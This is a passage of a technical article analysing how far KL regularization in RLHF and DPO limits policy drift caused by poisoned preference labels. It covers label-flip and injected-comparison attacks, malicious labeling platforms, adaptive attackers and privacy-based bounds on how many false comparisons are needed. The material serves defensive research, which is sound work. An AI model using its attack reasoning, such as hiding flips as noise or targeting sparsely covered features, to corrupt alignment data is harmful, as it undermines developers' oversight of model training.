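# KL regularization to a reference policy as a limit on drift caused by poisoned feedback

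## How a reference model anchors preference training, and how feedback is corrupted

Preference training adjusts a language model according to judgments about which of two responses is better. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most versions penalize the model for moving away from a frozen earlier copy, typically the SFT model. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, since it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and the frozen copy the *reference policy*. They usually measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

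The judgments often come from hired labelers, who can lie. Deliberately corrupting training data or feedback to change the resulting model is called *poisoning*. A penalty on moving away from the reference policy seems like a natural way to limit the effect of poisoning. If training can't move the policy far from the reference, then presumably false feedback can't either. How well the penalty works depends on how training turns comparisons into a policy and on which measure of distance matters.

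### From comparisons to a policy

The standard pipeline goes back to work at OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations and used their choices to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of its prose, and for summarization they used up to 60,000. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used pairs of summaries and described three steps that can be repeated: send pairs of responses to labelers, fit a reward model to the labelers' choices, and update the policy against the reward model. One pass through these steps is a *round*. A record that a labeler preferred one response to another is a *comparison*.

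A comparison carries no score, so the method needs an assumption that links choices to scores. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Nothing else about the rewards matters. Suppose a user asks whether a certain medicine is safe with alcohol, and the model can answer with a warning or with a careless reassurance. If labelers prefer the warning in 90 of 100 comparisons, the reward gap that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If they split evenly, the gap is zero.

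The *reward model* is a neural network, usually the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it by minimizing

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response in each comparison and $y_l$ the rejected one. It then stands in for the labelers, who could never keep up: Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labels per task and ran two million training episodes. In each episode the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) updates the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The penalty for leaving the reference enters as a deduction from the score. In implementations that work token by token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model's score usually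 arrives at the end of the response while the deduction falls on each token along the way.

### The penalized objective and its exact solution

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the policy $\pi$ from the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the reference gives the warning and the reassurance 50% each, and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.51. RLHF uses the first direction, which averages over the policy's own responses.

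The training objective is the expected reward minus the divergence, weighted by the *KL coefficient* $\beta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

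$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it in, the quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the first term can change, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$: the reference, with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

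The formula is easiest to use in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two responses' probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

In the medicine example, the reference policy is equally likely to give or omit the warning, and the reward gap is $\ln 9$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the warning at odds of 9 to 1, which matches the 90% calculated earlier. The odds rise to 81 to 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ and to about 3.5 billion to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. Typical values of $\beta$ are toward the small end of this range. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, while Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for one summarization dataset and 0.03 for another.

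Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta\log Z(x)$, and when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the $Z$ term cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then take the place of a reward model in the Bradley–Terry loss:

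$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement-learning loop, but the reference and $\beta$ are still there, inside the loss.

Real training only approximates $\pi^*$. The derivation lets the policy be any distribution. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, and they found a significant gap between it and the trained policy after two million episodes, which mostly closed with longer training. They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference. So $\beta$ penalizes divergence but does not by itself determine how far the policy moves. To reach a particular divergence, they adjusted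 $\beta$ during training, with a target of 6 nats for one style task and 10 for another.

### Why developers added the penalty

Without a KL penalty, the policy raises its reward model score by producing nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for positive sentiment with no KL term, the continuations included strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They used the penalty to keep the output varied, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues list two of these purposes, keeping the output varied and keeping it close to the reward model's training data. The 2026 textbook gives today's standard reason, that a policy trained only to maximize the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

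These purposes do not include defense against hostile labelers. The usual argument that staying close to the reference policy is safe assumes that the reward model is accurate near its training data and unreliable far from it. Poisoning makes the reward model wrong on the training data itself, so a policy that stays near the reference may still be in the region where the scores are false.

An accident at OpenAI gives some idea of how a model trained on a corrupted reward can stay fluent while behaving badly. Ziegler and colleagues report that a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while still keeping to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however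 innocent the prompt. The team was asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They described the output as "maximally bad", though a reversed reward is a far cruder corruption than a few false labels.

### Who can corrupt the comparisons

The weakest attacker is a labeler, who sees a prompt and responses that someone else chose and controls only which response is marked as preferred. Reversing that mark is a *label flip*. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious annotator with only this power arguably the most realistic case. Attacking this way is awkward because the response pairs are fixed and because, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out, a discrete preference affects the learned policy less directly and less predictably than a falsified numerical reward would.

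Adding whole comparisons gives the attacker more freedom, because they also choose the responses. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a strong attacker who knows the clean data, the reference policy and the training method, and who can construct response pairs that differ in any desired direction of the model's feature space. The attacker tries to bring the trained policy within a set distance of a chosen target by adding as few comparisons as possible. A crowd worker has almost none of this knowledge, but the company that runs the training might. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) studies a platform that selects the comparisons on one topic and flips some or all of them. It then runs the rest of the procedure as usual, using the poisoned reward model.

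Flipped preference labels are hard to spot because honest people often disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. A modest number of false labels could pass for ordinary noise, at least if the attacker spreads them out.

Attacks also differ in how long they last. In *offline* training, the developer collects one dataset and the attacker gets one chance to corrupt it. Ziegler and colleagues also ran an *online* version, in which labelers rated samples from the current policy and the reward model was retrained 19 more times after the first. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far, so a false comparison from an early batch presumably stays in the data for every later retraining unless someone removes it. In Ziegler and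 colleagues' online runs, quality checks might have exposed a poor worker only after some of that worker's labels had been used to train the reward model.

An *adaptive* attacker adjusts to what earlier rounds reveal. The OpenAI experiments did not include one, but their labeling setup suggests what one could see. Labelers received fresh samples from the current policy, so a dishonest labeler could check whether the last round's flipped labels had changed the policy and choose the next flips accordingly. A labeler would not normally see the reward model's scores, the value of $\beta$ or other labelers' choices, but an attacker who controlled the platform would see all three. There is little research on such attacks. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), in its overview of the field, cites seven experimental studies of poisoned offline RLHF and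 one study of attacks on online RLHF.

### Drift and the clean counterfactual

Nika and colleagues write $L(D, \mu)$ for the policy that a learning procedure $L$ produces from a dataset $D$ and a reference policy $\mu$. If $D$ is the clean dataset and $\widehat{D}$ the corrupted one, *poisoning-induced drift* is the difference between $L(\widehat{D}, \mu)$, the policy the developer got, and $L(D, \mu)$, the policy that clean feedback would have produced.

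Poisoned feedback can cause a policy to drift far from the one clean feedback would produce without moving it away from the reference. In the medicine example, with $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, clean feedback moves the policy to 90% warnings. If an attacker flips 40 of the 90 comparisons that favored the warning, the comparisons split evenly, the reward gap is zero and the policy stays at the reference. Its divergence from the clean policy is still 0.51 nats, and half of its answers are careless. If the attacker flips 80, the policy ends at 10% warnings. It is then 0.37 nats from the reference, the same distance as the clean policy, but 1.76 nats from the clean policy.

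In the exact solution, the reference cancels out when we compare policies trained from it on clean and poisoned feedback. The drift in log-odds between two responses is the change in their reward gap divided by $\beta$. However, a developer can readily compute only the distance to the reference, since nobody outside an experiment also trains the clean policy. Over several rounds, it also becomes harder to determine what the clean policy would have been. The responses that labelers compare in the second round come partly from the first round's policy, so clean feedback would have led to different pairs as well as different labels.

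Anchoring to a reference policy is claimed to cap how far corrupted feedback can shift behavior in one round. Two formal results support this claim. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a lemma showing that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy keeps every response's probability within a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$ of its reference value. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) bounds the effect of changing a single record. However, the cap is measured from the current reference, so if each round's policy becomes the reference for the next, the permitted shifts may add up. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose method moves the reference this way, notes that the change "effectively weakens the KL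 regularization".

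## One round with bounded corruption: the result of Zhang and colleagues

To guarantee that poisoning causes little drift, we need a limit on how far false records can move the rewards. Zhang and colleagues derive such a limit for one changed record. They wrote about privacy and ran no poisoning experiments, but the same mathematics applies to both. If an output barely depends on any one person's record, it reveals little about that person, and that person can do little to change it.

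### Differential privacy and the exponential mechanism

Differential privacy measures how much a randomized procedure depends on each record in its data. A procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Researchers call the guarantee pure when $\delta$ is zero. Changing one record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, which is about 1.1 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 2.7 for $\epsilon = 1$. A positive $\delta$ allows exceptions, which are usually rare.

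Zhang and colleagues treat two datasets as differing in one record when one record has been added or removed. A guarantee of $\epsilon$ under this definition becomes $2\epsilon$ when a record is replaced. They also use a weaker notion, label differential privacy, in which the datasets may differ only in the label of one comparison, as when an attacker flips a single label.

A standard way to get pure differential privacy is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It picks one option from a list, using a score $u(y; D)$ that depends on the private data. Let $\Delta$ be the most that one record can change any option's score. The mechanism then picks option $y$ with probability proportional to

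$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\, u(y; D)}{2\Delta}\right).$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has almost the same form as the exponential mechanism. It is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, with the reward in place of the score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ as an added weight. Matching the exponents gives $1/\beta = \epsilon/(2\Delta)$, or $\epsilon = 2\Delta/\beta$. A developer who samples an answer from the optimal policy is therefore running a version of the exponential mechanism, even without intending to, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ determines how private it is.

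### Why the exponent contains a 2

The first part of Lemma 1 in Zhang and colleagues' paper makes this precise, and its proof is short. Fix a prompt. Let $r$ be the reward that the developer would have fitted to clean data and $\hat r$ the one fitted to corrupted data, and suppose that $|\hat r(y) - r(y)| \le \Delta$ for every response. Write $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ for the two optimal policies, and $Z$ and $\hat Z$ for the sums that rescale them. Then

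$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - r(y)}{\beta}\right)\cdot\frac{Z}{\hat Z}.$$

The first factor is at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For the second, compare $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ with $\hat Z$ term by term. Each term of $Z$ is at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times the matching term of $\hat Z$, so the ratio of the sums is also at most $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Multiplying the two gives

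$$\frac{\hat\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \exp\!\left(\frac{2\Delta}{\beta}\right),$$

and swapping the two policies gives the matching lower limit, $\exp(-2\Delta/\beta)$.

The 2 arises because the response's own reward can rise by $\Delta$ while every competing reward falls by $\Delta$. Suppose the clean policy gives a careless reassurance 1% of the time, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.05$. If only the reassurance's reward rises, its share goes to about 1.6%. If the other rewards also fall, it goes to about 2.7%, just under the cap. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) likewise shows that the 2 in the exponential mechanism drops to 1 when adding a record can move scores in only one direction.

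The same paper also proves that, in the exponential mechanism, the log-odds between any two options change by at most $\epsilon$. This is stronger than $\epsilon$-privacy alone, which allows a change of up to $2\epsilon$. The result applies directly to the trained policy, so corruption shifts the log-odds between any two responses by at most $2\Delta/\beta$.

Similar results predate RLHF. *Privacy for Free* (2015) shows that releasing one sample from a Bayesian posterior is $4B$-differentially private for any prior if the absolute value of the log-likelihood is at most $B$. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) gives a similar bound for a wider family of exponentially weighted distributions and lists several earlier equivalent results. The prior cancels in all of these results, just as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels from the ratio above. The bound on drift therefore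 doesn't depend on the quality of the reference policy, as long as the clean and poisoned runs use the same one.

### What the cap allows

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the exponent is 1, so the cap lets a harmful answer that the clean policy gives once in 10,000 times become at most 2.7 times as common. With $\Delta = 0.5$, the exponent is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. The same answer could then make up 69% of responses even under the tighter limit on log-odds, so the cap gives no useful protection. Lowering $\beta$ also raises the cap. With $\beta = 0.03$, a reward change of 0.05 permits a factor of 28.

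Both values of $\Delta$ are plausible. In the medicine example, one flipped label leaves 89 of 100 comparisons in favor of the warning and shrinks the reward gap from 2.20 to 2.09. Only the gap matters, so we can split the change evenly between the two responses, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, this flip cuts the odds of a warning by a factor of 2.9. Thirteen flips leave 77 comparisons in favor of the warning, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.5 and cuts the odds by a factor of almost 20,000.

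Even then, the poisoned policy gives the warning at odds of about 177,000 to 1, because the clean policy gave it at 3.5 billion to 1. The cap limits how far the poisoned policy can move from the clean one, so the harm it permits depends on how strongly the clean policy favored the right answer. The same 20,000-fold drop in odds can reverse the model's behavior on a question where the clean policy was only fairly confident.

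### How far one record can move a reward

Lemma 1 takes $\Delta$ as given. Zhang and colleagues devote most of their paper to bounding it in three settings of increasing difficulty.

The simplest is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a fixed list of options and a dataset of noisy numerical ratings for each. The learner estimates each option's reward by its average rating and subtracts a pessimism penalty of $c/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of ratings for that option and $c$ is a constant. For ratings between 0 and $R$, adding or removing one rating changes the penalized estimate by at most

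$$\frac{2R}{N-1} + \frac{c}{2(N-1)^{3/2}}.$$

With $R = 1$ and no pessimism penalty, this is 0.05 for an option with 41 ratings and 0.5 for an option with five. These are the two values of $\Delta$ used earlier, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the guarantee against one false record weakens from a factor of 2.7 with 41 ratings to a factor of 22,000 with five. The option with the fewest ratings determines the guarantee for the whole list, and $\epsilon$ is roughly inversely proportional to that option's number of ratings.

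That condition is unrealistic for a language model, which can produce an astronomical number of responses, nearly all of them unrated. Zhang and colleagues partly address this in the second part of Lemma 1, which allows some options to have unreliable rewards if the policy almost never picks them, and includes their total probability in $\delta$. The pessimism penalty keeps that probability small because the penalty is largest for options with few ratings. For a fixed list of options, both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ go to zero as the dataset grows, if $c/\beta$ grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ratings but more slowly than that number raised to the power 3/2. The standard RLHF objective has no pessimism penalty, so it lacks this protection against unreliable rewards for rarely rated responses.

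The second setting, the linear contextual bandit, adds prompts and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the learner can estimate rewards for responses that nobody has rated. But a false rating changes the weights, which also changes the estimated rewards of other responses that share features with the rated one. The guarantee therefore needs more data. The ratings must cover every direction in the feature space, and for both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ to approach zero, coverage of the least-covered direction must grow at least as fast as the square root of the dataset size.

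The RLHF theorem keeps the linear reward and replaces ratings with comparisons. The features of a response form a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of length at most 1, the weight vector has length at most $B$, and the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison provides information about the direction in which its two responses differ. To measure coverage, take the matrix

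$$\sum_i \big(\phi(x_i,y_i^1)-\phi(x_i,y_i^2)\big)\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^1)-\phi(x_i,y_i^2)\big)^{\top}$$

and let $s$ be its smallest eigenvalue, which is the total information about the least-tested direction. One flipped label then changes the probability of any response by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$, with

$$\epsilon = \frac{2 + 2e^{2B}}{\beta\, s}.$$

The factor $e^{2B}$ appears because the logistic function is nearly flat when reward gaps are large, so the data constrain the weights only weakly and a single label can move them further. If $n$ comparisons cover $d$ features evenly, $s$ is on the order of $n/d$, and $\epsilon$ is on the order of $e^{2B}d/(\beta n)$.

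For a reward model with 1,000 features, $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, reducing $\epsilon$ to 1 requires about 168,000 comparisons if $s = n/d$. One flipped label then has a cap of 2.7. With $B = 3$, the same reduction requires about 8 million comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 labels. The calculated figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because some constants in Zhang and colleagues' paper differ by a factor of two between the main text and the appendix, but the scaling is clear.

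The assumption of even coverage is the least plausible of these conditions. If only one comparison in the dataset provides information about some feature, then $s$ is at most 4 and $\epsilon$ is at least 42, however large the rest of the dataset is. Rare topics and unusual phrasings probably produce many such features. An attacker who adds whole comparisons can target these features, whereas a labeler can exploit them only when they appear. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, but developers normally retrain the whole network that produces them, so applying the theorem to a real reward model is an inference.

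### From one false record to many

An attacker is unlikely to stop at one record. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, work out what a privacy guarantee implies against an attacker who changes $k$ of them. Let $J(D)$ be the attacker's expected cost, a non-negative number that is low when the attack succeeds. If the learner is $\epsilon$-private, then for any poisoned dataset $\widehat D$ within $k$ changes of the clean one,

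$$J(\widehat D) \ge e^{-k\epsilon} J(D).$$

The bound follows from changing the records one at a time. Each change lowers the probability that the cost exceeds any given level by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, so it lowers the average cost by at most the same factor, and $k$ changes lower it by a factor of at most $e^{k\epsilon}$. An attacker who wants to cut the average cost by a factor of $\tau$ must therefore change at least $(\ln\tau)/\epsilon$ records. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, halving the average cost takes at least seven records, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24.

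The argument applies to a single answer from a KL-regularized policy. Let the cost be 1 if the answer contains the warning and 0 otherwise, so that $J$ is the probability of a warning. If the clean policy warns 90% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, ten false records cannot push that below 33%. If one record moves every reward by at most $\Delta_1$, $k$ records move it by at most $k\Delta_1$, and any response's probability changes by a factor of at most $\exp(2k\Delta_1/\beta)$. Label flips suit this argument because they leave the prompts and responses unchanged, so the coverage $s$ stays the same at every step, provided the fitted weights stay within the bound $B$.

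The protection weakens quickly as $k$ grows. In the example with 168,000 comparisons, the cap is 2.7 for one flip but 22,000 for ten. Because the exponent is proportional to $k/n$, a larger dataset helps against a fixed number of false labels but not against a fixed share of them. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels in this example could flip 1,680 of them, which would make the exponent 1,680. Privacy therefore explains why a policy can resist a few bad comparisons, but it gives no meaningful guarantee against a labeling contractor who supplies 1% or more of the data.

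An attack can fail even when the guarantee is weak, so Ma and colleagues also tested attacks. They attacked small logistic and ridge regression models made private by adding noise during or after training. On a synthetic dataset of 317 points with $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing ten points did not significantly reduce the cost, but the attacks improved as $k$ rose from 20 to 100. On records of 310 orthopedic patients, the attack led the model to label a cluster of ten abnormal patients as normal. On 1,598 wines, with $\epsilon = 1$, altering 100 records made a poor wine score much better. All of these attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. The researchers suggest this could be because the limit ignores how a particular learner works or because their attacks were not the best possible. They made no comparable measurements for KL-regularized language models.

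They also show that approximate privacy is qualitatively weaker. Under pure privacy, the attacker can never bring a positive cost to zero, but under $(\epsilon,\delta)$-privacy a finite number of changes may be enough. The remedy based on pessimism protects rarely rated responses only in this weaker, approximate sense.

Other work does not rely on the KL penalty for its resistance to corruption. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) models adversarial corruption as a separate condition alongside privacy. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) divides a preference dataset into 20 parts, trains a DPO model on each and combines the models, so one false comparison can affect only one of the 20 models. In tests with up to nine poisoned examples, the basic method certified 20 to 26 tokens of output against one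 poisoned example, and about 8 tokens as the number grew. The certificates come from splitting the data and would not need a KL penalty.

### Caps that hold for any number of false comparisons

If the rewards stay within a known range, two further caps hold even when the attacker writes every label. They limit the distance from the reference. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest reward for a prompt. From the exact solution,

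$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

Since $Z$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy, $\log Z$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $r/\beta$. The first term lies in the same interval, which has length $R/\beta$, so every log-probability ratio is at most $R/\beta$ in absolute value. This generalizes the lemma by Wu, Yang and colleagues, which covers rewards between 0 and 1. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses the same limit to define the set of policies it considers.

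For the KL divergence, average the equation over the optimal policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} - \log Z = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\beta} + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The second step holds because $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = Z\,\pi^*(y)e^{-r(y)/\beta}$ must sum to one. Hoeffding's lemma states that, for a random quantity $X$ confined to an interval of length $L$, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^X]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[X] + L^2/8$. Here $X = -r/\beta$ and $L = R/\beta$, so the expectations cancel and

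$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{R^2}{8\beta^2}.$$

*Online Markov decision processes with Kullback-Leibler control cost* (2014) applies this argument to any two distributions of the exponential form. The rewards for the clean and poisoned policies differ by an amount that ranges over at most $2\Delta$, so the divergence between the policies is at most $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$, or 0.125 nats for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.05$. *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (2023) gives the constant $\epsilon^2/8$ for mechanisms of this type, which is the same result when $\epsilon = 2\Delta/\beta$.

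The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it also cannot exceed $R/\beta$. This is the lower of the two caps when $\beta$ is below $R/8$. For rewards that span one unit, the caps are as follows.

| KL coefficient β | Largest factor by which a response's probability can change from its reference value | Largest KL divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
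| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 300 trillion | 33 |

The last three rows use values of $\beta$ that developers have used. At $\beta = 0.1$ the cap allows 10 nats, as much as the larger of Ziegler and colleagues' two targets, so it restrains the policy no more than ordinary training does. The caps also depend on the developer keeping the scores within a fixed range, for instance by clipping them. A neural reward model's scores have no fixed range by default, and a few extreme rewards are enough to invalidate the guarantee.

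With $B = 1$, the rewards in the earlier example span at most two units, so no corruption can shift the log-odds between two responses by more than $2R/\beta = 40$. After 40 flips, the cap for $k$ records exceeds 40, and only the cap from the reward range limits the shift.

### Imperfect training and repeated answers

All of these results describe the exact optimum. Zhang and colleagues allow for inexact training if every response's log-probability is within $\hat\epsilon$ of its optimal value. The guarantee then weakens from $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon + 2\hat\epsilon$. This condition is hard to meet for long responses, because a response's log-probability is the sum over its tokens. Errors of 0.01 nats per token, all in the same direction, add up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which raises a cap of $e^1$ to $e^5$, or about 150.

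A training objective close to its maximum does not show that $\hat\epsilon$ is small. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* shows that a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy. This divergence is an average over responses, so it can hide large errors on rare ones. Suppose the optimal policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a thousand. The harmful answer is then 1,000 times as common, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, the objective is 0.0006 below its maximum, which is too little to notice on a training curve. Given the gap that Ziegler and colleagues found between the trained and optimal policies, there is little reason to assume that $\hat\epsilon$ is small.

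The guarantee also covers only one sampled answer to one prompt. For $T$ answers, Zhang and colleagues add the privacy losses, for a total of $T\epsilon$. If one false record can make a harmful answer 2.7 times as likely, it can make ten harmful answers in a row 22,000 times as likely. The importance of this depends on the attacker's goal. The expected number of harmful answers still rises by at most a factor of 2.7, because it is a sum of single-answer probabilities. The chance of at least one harmful answer can matter more when the model has many users. If the clean policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times, the chance of at least one in a million independent answers is 63%, and the permitted increase raises it to 93%.

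The cap applies to each prompt separately, so an attacker who wants to change the whole model can use the same false records to reach the cap on many prompts at once. The optimal policy is a fixed function of the data, with no randomness until someone samples from it. If the developer releases the policy itself, for example by publishing the weights, the randomness of sampling provides no privacy guarantee for that release.

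Methods that add noise before or during training can protect the policy itself, and users can then sample from it as often as they like. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that protects the privacy of each preference label. Its bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one is proportional to $1/[(e^{\epsilon}-1)^2 n]$, so stricter privacy requires more comparisons for the same quality. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for these extra comparisons by leaving the training algorithm unchanged and accepting the weaker guarantee, which they prove only for offline problems with a single stage. If poisoning in one round changes the reference for the next, the clean and poisoned runs no longer share a reference, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does not cancel.

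## The number of false comparisons needed to install a chosen policy in one round

The privacy argument limits how far a given number of false records can move a policy. Nika and colleagues answer the reverse question of how many false records an attacker needs to produce a particular policy. Their attacker writes new comparisons, including the responses. They treat RLHF without a KL penalty, RLHF with one, and DPO, so their results show how much the reference policy adds to the number of false comparisons needed. They prove theorems about simplified learners and report no experiments.

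### The attacker's problem

Write $\pi^\dagger$ for the target policy, such as one that usually leaves out the medicine warning, $\varepsilon$ for the permitted distance from it (not the privacy parameter), and $D_0$ for the developer's clean dataset of $n_0$ comparisons. With full knowledge of the training and a free choice of responses, the attacker picks the additions $D$ by solving

$$\min_{D}\; |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \big\|\pi^\dagger - L(D_0 \cup D,\ \pi_{\text{ref}})\big\|_1 \le \varepsilon.$$

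Here $L$ is the learning procedure, and the norm adds up the absolute differences in response probabilities, averaged over prompts.

The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, as in Zhang and colleagues' RLHF theorem. When there is a reference, both it and the target are *log-linear*, meaning that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives a response probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$. (The paper allows different features for rewards and policies, but using one set makes the formulas easier to compare.)

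### The price of a reward

Start with an empty dataset. Suppose the attacker writes $n$ copies of one comparison, whose preferred and rejected responses differ by the vector $z$. The developer fits the reward weights by minimizing

$$n\log\!\big(1+e^{-\omega^\top z}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of an extra penalty that keeps the rewards finite. At the minimum the gradient is zero. Taking its inner product with $\omega$ and writing $t = \omega^\top z$ for the fitted reward gap gives

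$$n\cdot\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} = \lambda\|\omega\|^2.$$

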